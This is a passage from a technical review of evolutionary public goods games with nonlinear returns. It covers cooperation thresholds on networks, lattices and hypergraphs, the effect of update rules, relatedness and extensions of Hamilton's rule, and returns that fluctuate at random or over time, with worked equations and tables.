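| 8 | 8.5 (10.3) | 7.4 (9) | 6.4 (7.9) |
| 20 | 26.3 (28.6) | 19.2 (21) | 13.4 (14.7) |
| 45 | 83.6 (86.3) | 44.1 (46) | 18.3 (19.0) |
| 100 | 315 (317) | 99 (101) | 9.4 (9.4) |

Under discounting, the required ratio rises faster with the number of neighbours than it does in the linear game. Under weak synergy, it rises until players have about 45 neighbours and then falls, so a moderate number is worst for cooperation. Li and colleagues also found that under stronger synergy, the required ratio falls from the start.

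They explain the rise and fall as a competition between local clustering and growing returns. In small groups, one additional cooperating neighbour makes a large difference, but returns have little room to grow. In large groups, the additional neighbour hardly matters, but each contribution can build on many others. This explains why the network's advantage fades as neighbours are added. However, the values in brackets, which are for a well-mixed population without clusters, also rise and fall. Most of the initial rise therefore comes from diluting each contributor's share.

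The table also qualifies the claim in the paper's title. With 45 neighbours, the required ratio is 18.3 for synergy on a network, 19.0 for synergy without the network and 44.1 for the network without synergy, so the combination is better than either alone. The title's claim seems to rest on comparing a moderate number of neighbours with a very large one, which changes the group size as well as the structure.

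In the linear game, the same threshold determines whether cooperator mutants do better than neutral ones and whether defector mutants do worse. With nonlinear returns, the two thresholds differ. With 20 neighbours and synergy ($w = 1.05$), cooperators can resist defector mutants once the ratio exceeds 9.8 but can invade only above 13.4, because a contribution is most valuable where cooperators are already common. With discounting ($w = 0.95$), a contribution is most valuable where cooperators are rare, so they can invade above 26.3 but resist defector mutants only above 36.7.

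Li and colleagues checked their thresholds for invasion in simulations with 400 players and $w$ between 0.9 and 1.1. The simulations agreed well with the thresholds, including on random networks where players had different numbers of neighbours, but less well for synergy with an average of ten neighbours. Their equations should be less reliable for strongly nonlinear returns, because they apply the return to the average number of cooperators in a group, while the average payoff also depends on how much that number varies.

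### Clusters on a lattice

Hauert simulated the $w$ model on a square lattice where players had eight neighbours and formed groups with a random selection of them. He compared death-birth updating with two other rules. In the imitation rule, a player looks at a random neighbour's payoff and may copy the neighbour if that payoff is higher than its own. Birth-death updating is the Moran process, except that the offspring replaces a random neighbour of the parent.

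The lattice affected the game's four regimes differently. Where cooperation takes over in a well-mixed population, it also took over on the lattice. In the bistable regime, cooperators needed a much smaller initial share to take over. Where defection takes over in a well-mixed population, cooperators could survive in clusters, but only over a limited range of costs. In groups of five with a linear return, cooperators needed $r$ above about 2.5 to survive.

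The update rule made a large difference in this last regime. With $w = 0.9$ and $cN/b = 1.15$, cooperators go extinct in a well-mixed population. On the lattice, they made up about a third of the population under imitation, 18% under birth-death updating and 90% under death-birth updating.

In the coexistence regime, the lattice could also reduce cooperation. Hauert chose three games whose well-mixed equilibrium is 50% cooperators. Under the imitation rule, the most strongly discounted game ($w = 0$) ended with about a third of players cooperating, a game with $w = 0.5$ stayed near one half, and a game with $w = 0.8$ ended with only patches of defectors. Under the other two rules, cooperation increased in all three games.

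The game with $w = 0$ is a volunteer's dilemma, in which a compact cluster of cooperators is wasteful. In the simulation, cooperators formed thin filaments instead, and groups with many cooperators were rarer than under random mixing. As $w$ approaches 1, a cooperator loses less from having other cooperators nearby, and clustering becomes an advantage.

Shi, Zhuang and Wang (2018), in *Effect of depreciation of the public goods in spatial public goods games*, studied a different nonlinear return on a lattice with four neighbours. Each player's payoff came only from the group centred on itself. If $k$ of the $N$ members cooperated, the multiplication factor was

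$$r\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The full factor $r$ applies only when everyone cooperates. The game is linear at $\beta = 0$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the return rise more steeply but lowers the payoff in every mixed group. Even so, cooperation was highest at intermediate values, around $\beta = 1$. At $r = 4.5$, cooperators survived in small clusters when $\beta = 0.2$ and spread in large clusters when $\beta = 1$, but defectors took over their clusters when $\beta = 1.8$.

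Shi and colleagues attribute this to diversity in the multiplication factor, which differs between groups and changes over time. Payoffs at the edges of clusters may explain it more directly. Suppose $c = 1$ and a single-file line of defectors extends into a cluster of cooperators. The defector at the tip has three cooperating neighbours, while the cooperator in front of it is in a group with four cooperators. At a corner of the cluster, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours faces a defector with one. The table gives the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's at $r = 4.5$.

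| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the tip of a line of defectors | −0.10 | +0.26 | +0.33 |
| At a corner of the cluster | +0.80 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

With a linear return, defectors can cut into a cluster of cooperators. When the return rises too steeply, cooperators at the corners earn barely more than the defectors beside them. Cooperators have a clear advantage in both places only at the intermediate value. Rising returns may therefore explain the result without a separate benefit from diversity.

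### Groups as links of their own

When neighbours host the games, the pairwise links determine the groups. Three colleagues who write one paper together have the same network as three who write a separate paper with each partner, although only the first three form a group. A hypergraph removes this ambiguity by letting a link, called a hyperedge, join any number of players. Each hyperedge is one group playing one game, and a player can belong to several groups.

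*Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues, 2021) showed that the public goods game on hypergraphs with groups of equal size follows the replicator equation in the well-mixed limit. In later calculations for nonlinear games, summarised by Llabrés and colleagues, hypergraphs promoted cooperation more than well-mixed populations or pairwise networks did. These calculations assumed weak selection and death-birth updating.

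An exact method for such games traces strategies back to common ancestors, but the number of equations grows so fast with group size that it is impractical for groups of four or more. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method for large, regular hypergraphs. It extends pair approximation by tracking how often each group composition occurs, instead of tracking only pairs.

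Suppose every player belongs to $M$ groups of $N$. Over its other $M-1$ groups, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating co-player than a defector has. In the linear game, the resulting threshold under death-birth updating is

$$r > \frac{NM}{M+1},$$

which Sheng and colleagues calculate for groups of two and three. For groups of three with synergy factor $w$, it becomes

$$r > \frac{36M^2(2M-1)}{(M+1)\left[w^2(4M^2+3)+w(8M^2-6)+3(2M-1)^2\right]}.$$

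| Groups per player | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.22 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3.59 | 2.40 | 1.22 |
| Very many | 4.24 | 3.00 | 1.64 |

The threshold rises steadily with the number of groups each player joins, even under synergy. It doesn't eventually fall, as it does in Li and colleagues' model, because joining more groups of three doesn't make any group larger. Structure helps cooperation most when each player belongs to few groups, since one additional cooperator then makes up more of that player's surroundings.

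When players belong to very many groups, the threshold approaches $18/(w^2+2w+3)$, which lies between the values of $r$ at which full defection and full cooperation change stability in a well-mixed population. The same limit follows from the well-mixed condition for a cooperator mutant to have a higher fixation probability than a neutral one, $3d_0 + 2d_1 + d_2 > 0$. The limit therefore comes from using fixation probability as the test of success and doesn't require spatial structure, although Sheng and colleagues describe spatial structure as selecting a single threshold from the range between the two stability values.

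The paper also states that groups of three always need a higher benefit-to-cost ratio than pairs. This is true for linear and discounted returns, but the paper's formulas give the opposite result under strong synergy. At $w = 3$ and with very many groups per player, the threshold is 1.2 for pairs and 1.0 for groups of three, because the third contribution is valuable enough to outweigh the greater dilution.

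In simulations with 95 players, the fixation probabilities agreed well with the approximation for linear donation games and for public goods games. The approximation was also accurate in further simulations on random hypergraphs and on some hypergraphs where players belonged to different numbers of groups.

### Networks of any shape

For linear returns, Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, extended the analysis to networks that need not be regular. Players in their games take part in groups hosted by their neighbours. Wang and Su trace the ancestry of two players' strategies back to a common source. The more recent that source, the more likely the two players are to have the same strategy. Solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair of players, gives the times back to these common sources, which are then used to calculate the exact threshold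 for cooperation under weak selection.

The method also accounts for loops, which pair approximation ignores. On a large square lattice where each player has eight neighbours, the death-birth threshold is about 5.79, compared with 7.36 from Li and colleagues' formula. Many of a player's neighbours on this lattice are also neighbours of each other, so they share several games.

On a star, where one central player (the hub) is linked to everyone else, the threshold under death-birth updating is $r = 4$. Each outer player, or leaf, is in two games, one with only the hub and one with everybody. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. All leaves receive the same share from the large game. A cooperating leaf receives $rc/2$ more from its small game than a defecting one does, but it contributes $2c$ over both games, so it has the advantage when $r > 4$.

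Wang and Su describe the star as particularly favourable to cooperation, but it doesn't sustain costly help in the way the lattice does. A leaf that switches to contributing gets back $r/2$ of one contribution and a small part of the other, so at $r = 4$ contributing already raises its own payoff. Joining two large stars by their hubs reduces the threshold to 1.82 under death-birth updating if payoffs are averaged over a player's games. A leaf would then lose by contributing, yet selection favours cooperators.

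Wang and Su also calculated thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight players. Under each of three update rules, about 99% had a threshold of at most 30, and only the fully connected networks never supported cooperation. Selection therefore favours cooperators on almost every network if the return is high enough. But 30 is a high limit, because groups in these networks have at most eight members, so contributors always get back more than they put in once $r$ exceeds 8.

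The same difficulty affects Wang and Su's four empirical networks, which describe alliances among tribes in New Guinea, schoolchildren's preferred work partners, feeding relationships in the Everglades and contact between barn swallows. The thresholds were 1.4 to 2.3 times the average number of neighbours. For the tribes this means $r$ between about 13 and 17, although the average group has only about eight members. Wang and Su acknowledge that these networks are less favourable to cooperation than regular ones with the same average number of neighbours, and that structure can't fully explain cooperation in them.

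### Mixing pairs with larger groups

Real populations have groups of different sizes, which may also have different returns. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks* (2025) reports that variation in group size lowers the threshold for cooperation in multiplayer snowdrift games but has almost no effect in public goods games. In Llabrés and colleagues' model, where each group size has its own synergy factor, full cooperation and a mixture of cooperators and defectors can both be stable. To see why, let a fraction $\theta$ of games have three players and synergy factor $w_3$, while the rest have two players and synergy factor $w_2$.

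In a well-mixed population, the average gain from switching to cooperation, divided by the cost, is

$$\frac{g(x)}{c} = (1-\theta)\frac{r}{2}\bigl[1+(w_2-1)x\bigr] + \theta\,\frac{r}{3}\bigl[1+(w_3-1)x\bigr]^2 - 1.$$

If the two-player game has discounting, its term falls linearly as cooperators become more common. If the three-player game has synergy, its term rises at an increasing rate. The two-player term can dominate when cooperators are rare, because few groups of three then have enough cooperators to benefit from synergy, but the three-player term can overtake it once cooperators are common.

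Suppose that a tenth of the games have three players, with $w_2 = 0.5$, $w_3 = 3$ and $r = 2.1$. Then

$$\frac{g(x)}{c} = 0.015 - 0.1925x + 0.28x^2 .$$

The gain is positive at $x = 0$, so rare cooperators can invade. It becomes negative at $x = 0.09$, because players in pairs too often meet someone who already contributes. It becomes positive again at $x = 0.60$, where the synergy in groups of three makes up for the losses in pairs, and stays positive up to $x = 1$. The population therefore has two stable states, a mixture with 9% cooperators and full cooperation, separated by a threshold at 60% cooperators.

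The two stable states coexist over only a narrow range of returns. The table gives the outcomes for different values of $r$, with the other parameters unchanged.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio r | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1.90 | Full defection |
| 1.90 to 2.07 | Full defection and full cooperation |
| 2.07 to 2.14 | A mixture and full cooperation |
| Above 2.14 | Full cooperation |

If $r$ slowly rises in a population with almost no cooperators, cooperation first appears at $r = 2.07$. The share of cooperators grows to 34% as $r$ approaches 2.14 and then jumps to 100%. If $r$ falls again, full cooperation persists until $r$ drops below 1.90.

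The stable mixture always lies below the dividing line in this model. Each game's contribution to the average gain is either a straight line or a curve that bends upwards, so the sum of these contributions can't rise and then fall. Unlike a threshold game, mixing two group sizes therefore can't make full defection and a mixture stable at the same time. Groups of a single size can produce a similar pattern if some games are synergistic and others discounting (see the later section on random returns).

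### Hubs and starting positions

Llabrés and colleagues then simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs, using $w_2 = 0.5$ and $w_3 = 1.5$. Each player belonged to an average of six pairs and two groups of three. With these values of $w_2$ and $w_3$ in a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors coexist when $r$ is between 2.18 and 2.67, and the share of cooperators rises smoothly from zero to one across that range.

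On regular hypergraphs, where everyone belongs to the same number of groups of each size, the results were almost the same as in the well-mixed population. But on scale-free hypergraphs, where a few players (hubs) belong to many groups and most belong to few, cooperation appeared at lower values of $r$, and the share of cooperators could change abruptly. Some populations had two stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors, alongside full defection or full cooperation.

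The starting positions of cooperators also mattered on scale-free hypergraphs. When the 5% of players who initially cooperated were the best-connected players, the population reached full cooperation at much lower returns than when they were the least-connected. With the least-connected players as initial cooperators, it needed a higher return than a well-mixed population did. A mean-field equation can't capture this difference, because it describes the population only by its share of cooperators.

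Cooperators starting on hubs also did better when the players in the most pairs were in the most groups of three as well. A stronger positive correlation between a player's number of pairs and number of groups of three lowered the return needed for a large majority to cooperate. If the correlation was negative, its strength made little difference.

Wang and Su found that hubs were less favourable to cooperation in linear games on ordinary networks. With 100 players and payoffs averaged over each player's games, moderate inequality in the number of neighbours slightly helped cooperation, but strong inequality hindered it. Llabrés and colleagues added up payoffs instead, so hubs could earn more by playing more games, which makes successful hubs more likely to be copied. The two models also differ in their returns and in how they form groups, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains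 the contrasting results.

### How the update rule changes the effect of structure

The close match between regular hypergraphs and well-mixed populations may seem to contradict Sheng and colleagues' finding of lower thresholds on regular hypergraphs. Llabrés and colleagues attribute their result to their update rule, which is pairwise comparison with role models drawn from a player's own groups.

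Suppose the linear game is played on a large hypergraph with few loops, where each player belongs to $M$ groups of $N$, and a cooperator and a defector in the same group compare payoffs. Both receive the same share from that group. In its other $M-1$ groups, the cooperator gets back $(M-1)b/N$ from its own contributions. It also has, on average, one more cooperating co-player in those groups than the defector, which adds another $b/N$. Its total advantage is $Mb/N$, while its contributions cost $Mc$. Cooperation is therefore favoured only if $r > N$, as in a large well-mixed population.

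Cooperators still cluster, but the benefit only offsets the help that the cooperator gives to its competitor. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of a vacant site and usually aren't in the same group, so the cooperator's advantage rises to $(M+1)b/N$, which gives Sheng and colleagues' lower threshold. The same cancellation occurs when neighbours host the games on a large regular network without short loops, so changing from death-birth updating to pairwise comparison raises the threshold from $N^2/(N+2)$ back to $N$.

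The update rule can reverse the effect of a change in network structure. Wang and Su linked the leaves of a large star in pairs, so that each pair formed a triangle with the hub. This lowered the threshold from 4 to 3.38 under death-birth updating but raised it from 4 to 5.25 under pairwise comparison. Other networks with many triangles also helped cooperation under death-birth updating but had little effect under pairwise comparison.

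Under all these rules, players copy or descend from one individual, but they might instead respond to a whole group. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (2025) compares five update rules and finds very different dynamics. The threshold was particularly low when players chose a successful group and then copied a random member of it. Group-based rules favoured cooperation more than pairwise rules on most of the hypergraphs studied. This may be because a successful group tends to contain many cooperators, even though its defectors earn the most.

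Sheng and colleagues consider players whose choices depend on both payoffs and how common each strategy is in a group. The threshold for cooperation rises if players conform, so that a majority attracts more than its proportional share of imitators, and falls if they prefer unusual strategies. Conformity hinders any rare strategy, even one that benefits the group.

Biologists and social scientists therefore need to know how strategies spread before they can predict how a network will affect cooperation. Death-birth updating may suit organisms that compete for vacant territory, whereas pairwise comparison may better describe people who copy successful acquaintances. Lin, Zhou and Fang (2026) note in *Structure-aware imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* that researchers have concentrated on the effects of structure and still poorly understand how imitation rules interact with groups.

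## Synergy among relatives

Cooperators meet each other on networks because offspring settle near their parents, and in groups of relatives because relatives tend to inherit the same strategy. Biologists usually measure this tendency with a single number, relatedness. It is all they need to know about how groups form when returns are linear, but two populations with the same relatedness can have different outcomes when returns are nonlinear.

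### Hamilton's rule

One definition of relatedness, used by van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, compares the co-players of cooperators and defectors:

$$\kappa = P(C \mid C) - P(C \mid D).$$

The first term is the probability that a cooperator's co-player cooperates, and the second is the probability that a defector's co-player cooperates. Biologists usually write relatedness as $r$, but $\kappa$ avoids confusion with the multiplication factor. Relatedness is zero when groups form at random and one when every group consists of clones.

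Suppose players meet in pairs, and a cooperator pays $c$ to give its partner a benefit $B$. Cooperators earn $P(C \mid C)B - c$ on average and defectors earn $P(C \mid D)B$. The difference is $\kappa B - c$, so cooperation spreads if $\kappa B > c$, a rule the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the rule predicts they will help each other if the benefit is more than twice the cost, as *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* notes.

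In the linear public goods game, a cooperator has on average $\kappa(N-1)$ more cooperating co-players than a defector has. Each of them gives it $b/N$, and it gets another $b/N$ back from its own contribution. Cooperation therefore spreads if

$$r > \frac{N}{1+\kappa(N-1)}.$$

For groups of five, the threshold falls from 5 among strangers to 2.5 at $\kappa = 1/4$ and to 1 among clones.

### Equal relatedness, different outcomes

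Groups of five can be formed from clonal families in two ways that both give a relatedness of 0.2. In the first population, a fifth of the groups each consist of a single family and the rest consist of unrelated individuals. A rare cooperator therefore has four cooperating co-players a fifth of the time and none otherwise. In the second, every group contains two pairs of clones and one unrelated member, so a rare cooperator has one cooperating co-player four fifths of the time and none otherwise. The average is 0.8 cooperating co-players in both populations.

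The table gives a rare cooperator's average payoff with $c = 1$. Defectors earn nothing at this stage, so cooperators spread if this payoff is positive. The last column applies Hamilton's rule, using the costs and benefits of a lone contribution.

| Game | Some single-family groups | Pairs in every group | Hamilton's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (b = 4) | +0.44 | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Synergy (b = 4, w = 1.2) | +0.83 | +0.57 | +0.44 |
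| Discounting (b = 6, w = 0.8) | +0.77 | +0.97 | +1.16 |
| Three contributors needed (B = 10) | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Cooperators do better under synergy if they are concentrated in a few groups, where their contributions build on each other, and better under discounting if they are spread more evenly. In the threshold game, pairs of cooperators never reach the threshold, but families of five do. Hamilton's rule gives the wrong answer for those families because a lone contribution benefits no one.

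Such a violation is hard to observe. As van Veelen points out, if synergy lets cooperators invade where the rule predicts they can't, their spread moves the population out of the state where the rule fails. But with diminishing returns, the population can settle at a mixture where the rule is wrong. In an example where benefits grow with the square root of the number of cooperators, the population settles at 47% cooperators, although the rule predicts that cooperation should keep spreading.

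### Extending the rule

For pairs, one additional term corrects the rule. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* discusses a standard model in which two cooperators who meet each receive a bonus $D$, which is negative if their contributions are worth less together. A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability $\kappa + (1-\kappa)x$, so cooperation spreads if

$$\kappa B + [\kappa + (1-\kappa)x]\,D > c.$$

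This is a version of a rule that the biologist David Queller proposed. The second coefficient depends on $x$, so whether cooperation is advantageous can change as it spreads. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) describes Hamilton's and Queller's rules as the simplest members of a family of rules that adds a term for each kind of nonlinear effect.

Larger groups require more information about who is related to whom. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) notes that synergy generally requires correlations among three individuals, which are much more tedious to calculate than those between two. *Evolutionary dynamics of n-player games played by relatives* (Ohtsuki, 2014) provides a general method for larger groups. *Hamilton's rule in finite populations and synergistic interactions* (2016) describes an exception. In two-player games with weak selection and rare mutation,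 a synergistic interaction is equivalent to a closely related additive one, so ordinary relatedness is enough.

Some biologists instead keep the original rule and redefine its costs and benefits as slopes in a linear regression of reproductive success on genes. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* explains that the rule then always gives the correct direction of change. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, objects that researchers must already know that direction to calculate the slopes. With nonlinear effects, the slopes are also of little use for predicting what would happen at other times or under other conditions. Allen adds that van Veelen's version doesn't predict the outcome of selection either, but its parameters describe the interaction better. Both approaches give the same direction of selection in a given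 population. Predicting equilibria requires knowing how payoffs change with the number of cooperators, which a single fitted slope doesn't show.

### How relatedness moves the equilibria

In *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014) assume that mutations have small effects, which avoids the need for higher-order correlations. Everyone inherits a probability $x$ of contributing, and a mutant's probability differs only slightly from the others'. The number of contributing co-players then stays almost binomial, and pairwise relatedness is sufficient.

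The gain from switching now includes the effect on relatives. If a player's contribution changes its own payoff by $d_j$ and its co-players' total payoff by $e_j$, selection acts on the average of $d_j + \kappa e_j$. In the $w$ model, each co-player receives the same share of a contribution as the contributor does, so

$$g(x) = [1+\kappa(N-1)]\,\frac{b}{N}(1-x+wx)^{N-1} - c.$$

Relatedness has the same effect as dividing the cost by $1+\kappa(N-1)$. The table applies this to the earlier examples of synergy ($b = 4$, $w = 1.2$) and discounting ($b = 6$, $w = 0.8$), with $N = 5$ and $c = 1$.

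| Relatedness κ | Synergy: barrier to cooperation | Discounting: stable level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | None | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | None | 1 |

In the synergy example, the barrier disappears at $\kappa = 1/16$, because a lone contributor loses 0.2 while its four co-players gain 3.2 in total, and one sixteenth of 3.2 is 0.2. Above this relatedness, cooperation can spread when rare, which no amount of synergy could achieve among unrelated players.

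Among clones, selection maximises the group's payoff, which doesn't always require everyone to contribute. With stronger discounting ($w = 0.5$), clones contribute 72% of the time, the level found earlier to be best for the group.

Peña and colleagues use a scaled form of relatedness, $\kappa$, that also accounts for competition between relatives. If offspring stay near their parents, helpers benefit their relatives, but those relatives compete for the same places to breed. In one standard model, these effects cancel exactly if all adults die after reproducing, so $\kappa$ is zero however few offspring leave. In groups of five, if half the adults survive and 10% of offspring leave, $\kappa$ is about 0.08, which would be enough to remove the barrier in the synergy example.

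### Who receives the benefit

Peña and colleagues distinguish synergies of scale, where each further contribution adds more or less than the last, as in the $w$ model, from synergies of kind, where a contribution affects cooperators and defectors differently. They compare an ordinary public good, which benefits the whole group, with two games in which only one of the two types benefits.

Only defectors benefit when some cells of the gut bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* burst and release substances that trigger inflammation. The inflammation removes competitors, but the cells that burst don't survive to gain from it. Sterile workers in social insects similarly help others reproduce. In other cases only cooperators benefit, as when the meat from a hunt goes only to the hunters. Likewise, some cells of the bacterium *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* carry a small ring of DNA that makes infected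 plants produce a food only those cells can use.

Let $B_j$ be the benefit to each recipient when $j$ members contribute, and let $a_j$ be the amount that one more contributor adds to it. The gains from switching for a player with $j$ contributing co-players are:

| Who benefits | Player's own gain | Co-players' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $a_j - c$ | $(N-1)a_j$ |
| Defectors only | $-B_j - c$ | $(N-1-j)a_j$ |
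| Cooperators only | $B_{j+1} - c$ | $j\,a_j$ |

If only defectors benefit, unrelated players never gain by contributing. Relatedness can help the first contributors spread, because everyone else in their group benefits. But it can't make full cooperation stable, because if the last defector switched, no one would be left to receive the benefit. With a linear return, the outcome is therefore either full defection or a mix of contributors and defectors.

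If only cooperators benefit, relatedness can stabilise full cooperation. But if the first contributor in a group of defectors gains less than it gives up, cooperation can't spread from zero at any level of relatedness, because that contributor helps no one else.

In groups of 20 with discounting ($w = 0.7$), where contributing costs 3.5 times the benefit a lone contributor gives each recipient, some cooperation is stable above a relatedness of 0.13 if everyone benefits. The threshold is about 0.18 if only defectors benefit and 0.70 if only cooperators do.

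Synergies of kind and scale can also work against each other. Suppose only defectors benefit but returns rise ($w = 1.25$), and contributing costs 15 times the benefit from a lone contributor. As cooperation becomes more common, each contribution is worth more to every recipient, but there are fewer recipients, so the average gain can rise and then fall. At a relatedness of 0.65, the model has a barrier at 10% cooperation and a stable mixture at 54%. Below a relatedness of 0.55 there is no cooperation, and above 0.79 the barrier disappears. The same pattern can arise when only cooperators benefit and returns diminish strongly. In this model, both cases require relatedness to produce the pattern.

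### From kin to strangers

In Peña and colleagues' model, relatedness can't remove the barrier to cooperation in a game with a strict threshold of more than one contributor. Mutants in a population of defectors contribute only slightly more often than the defectors do, so a mutant and its relatives almost never reach the threshold together. Kristensen and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their mutants always contribute, so a mutant with enough relatives in its group reaches the threshold immediately.

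The modelled population is infinitely large and reproduces clonally. Each individual inherits a fixed strategy, and its payoff determines how many offspring it has. All offspring compete in one global pool, so helping relatives doesn't increase competition among them. Everyone shares the meat from a successful hunt. Cooperators do worse than defectors when a hunt fails, but a cooperator in a successful hunt does better than a defector in a failed one.

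In Kristensen and colleagues' model, groups form one member at a time, under one of three rules. A leader may recruit everyone, each existing member may be equally likely to recruit the next, or members may attract their kin while the group as a whole attracts strangers. They define homophily as the expected proportion of recruits who are related to an existing member. They calculate the probability of every division of the group into families, which also gives the correlations among three or more members.

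Under the leader rule, the payoffs in the two hunts described earlier imply these levels of homophily:

| | Five cooperators needed | Four cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation can persist above | 12% | 0% |
| Rare cooperators can invade above | 49% | 30% |
| Rare defectors can't invade above | 39% | 49% |

In the hunt that needs five cooperators, cooperation collapses if homophily slowly falls to 12%, and rare cooperators can't return until homophily rises above 49%.

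The distribution of relatives within a group also affects whether cooperators can invade. If all members recruit, rare cooperators need 61% homophily to invade when a hunt needs five cooperators and 42% when it needs four. With five needed, the required pairwise relatedness is 0.36, compared with 0.30 under the leader rule. A leader gathers relatives into one large family, while recruitment by all members tends to split the group into several smaller ones. Kristensen and colleagues find similar dynamics under all three rules and when an S-shaped benefit replaces the strict threshold.

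The model shows only that this history is possible. Kristensen and colleagues impose the decline in homophily instead of deriving it. As evidence that social networks widened, they cite the increasing distance over which early humans and their relatives moved materials, from about 13 kilometres before 1.6 million years ago to hundreds of kilometres after 130,000 years ago. This suggests contact beyond the family, but it doesn't show who hunted with whom or how payoffs depended on the number of hunters. Those payoffs matter because cooperation survives among strangers in only one of the two examples.

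The model also leaves out cognitive evolution and strategies that depend on who else is in the group. An individual that cooperated with kin and defected among strangers could keep the benefits of family hunts without sacrificing anything to help strangers. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the main challenge may have been overcoming a bias towards kin, perhaps through new cues for cooperation such as a shared fate. Their model doesn't explain how people overcame this bias.

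## Returns that fluctuate at random or over time

Weather, seasons and markets can all change what a contribution is worth, whatever the players do. It's tempting to replace such a varying return with its average. This works for the linear game in a large, well-mixed population, but it fails when the synergy factor varies. (If players' own behaviour alters the return, as in Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, a model has to track both together.)

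### When only the average matters

Let the multiplication factor in the linear game be a function of time, $r(t)$. The replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,c\left(\frac{r(t)}{N}-1\right).$$

Dividing by $x(1-x)$ turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of the log-odds of cooperation, $\ln[x/(1-x)]$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = c\left(\frac{r(t)}{N}-1\right).$$

Because the right-hand side doesn't contain $x$, the log-odds change by $cT(\bar r/N-1)$ over a period of length $T$, where $\bar r$ is the time average of $r(t)$. Cooperation takes over if $\bar r$ exceeds $N$ and dies out if it is lower, however widely or irregularly $r(t)$ varies.

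Suppose $N = 5$ and $c = 1$, and $r$ alternates between 3 and 8, staying at each value for 10 units of time. The log-odds of cooperation fall by 4 in each phase when $r = 3$ and rise by 6 in each phase when $r = 8$. A population that starts with 50% cooperators drops to 2%, recovers to 88%, drops to 12% and then reaches 98%. Since the average $r$ of 5.5 exceeds $N$, cooperators eventually take over.

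Large swings in the log-odds can eliminate cooperators from a finite population. If each phase lasts 50 units, the first poor phase reduces the log-odds by 20, which leaves two cooperators per billion players. A population of a million would almost certainly lose them all before conditions improved. For a sine wave with amplitude $r_1$ and period $\tau$, the log-odds oscillate over a range of $c\,r_1\tau/(\pi N)$, so slow, strong oscillations carry the greatest risk of extinction.

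### Separate generations

The benchmark also assumes that reproduction is continuous. Allahverdyan, Babajanyan and Hu (2019), in *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment*, explain that growth rates add up in continuous time, so their arithmetic average determines long-term growth. With separate generations, growth factors multiply, so their geometric average determines long-term growth instead. Stollmeier and Nagler (2018), in *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs*, compare a population whose growth factor alternates between 1 and 1.1 with one whose factor alternates between 0.6 and 1.5. Both factors average 1.05, but the first population grows and the second shrinks, because $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$.

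Variation therefore harms whichever strategy has the more variable payoff. In the linear game, this is cooperation, because a cooperator receives everything a defector does, plus a share of its own contribution. Suppose players in groups of five have a background fitness of 10, and $r$ alternates between 1 and 9 from one generation to the next. The average is exactly 5, so neither type would have an advantage in continuous time. But the fitness of rare cooperators alternates between 9.2 and 10.8, while that of defectors stays at 10. Relative to defectors, cooperators decline by 0.6% every two generations.

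Kroumi and Lessard (2022), in *Average abundancy of cooperation in multi-player games with random payoffs*, find a related effect in a finite population with mutation and weak selection. In their linear game, a contribution benefits only the other members of the group. Changes in the benefit therefore affect cooperators and defectors equally, so its variance has no effect on the average share of cooperators. Variance in the cost lowers that share, because only cooperators bear the cost. A positive covariance between cost and benefit raises it, because cooperators then tend to receive more when the cost is high. Cooperators are more abundant than defectors only if this covariance exceeds the variance of the cost by more than twice the average cost (all suitably scaled). Neither group size nor the mutation rate affects this condition.

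Variation can also help cooperators, if it mainly affects defectors' payoffs. One of Stollmeier and Nagler's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with $R = 3$, $S = 1$, $T = 4$ and a background fitness of 10. The payoff for mutual defection alternates around an average of 2. If the two values are 7 and −3, defectors in a population of defectors have a fitness of 17 in one generation and 7 in the next, for a product of 119. A rare cooperator has a fitness of 11 in both generations, for a product of 121, so cooperators can invade. Defectors can still invade a population of cooperators, because their fitness there is 14 and the cooperators' is 13. The two types therefore coexist, as in a snowdrift game, even though the average payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

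Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, describe another way random returns can favour cooperation. Individuals who pool and share their resources face smaller fluctuations, so their resources grow faster in the long run.

### Why variation in synergy does not average out

The multiplication factor enters the gain from switching as a simple multiple, but the synergy factor $w$ enters as a power. The average gain derived earlier, $g(x) = \frac{b}{N}(1-x+wx)^{N-1} - c$, has the second derivative with respect to $w$

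$$\frac{b}{N}(N-1)(N-2)\,x^2\,(1-x+wx)^{N-3}.$$

This is positive for $N \geq 3$ in any mixed population, so the gain is a convex function of $w$. By Jensen's inequality, variation in $w$ around a given average raises the expected gain. With $N = 2$, the gain is linear in $w$, so variation has no effect on the expected gain.

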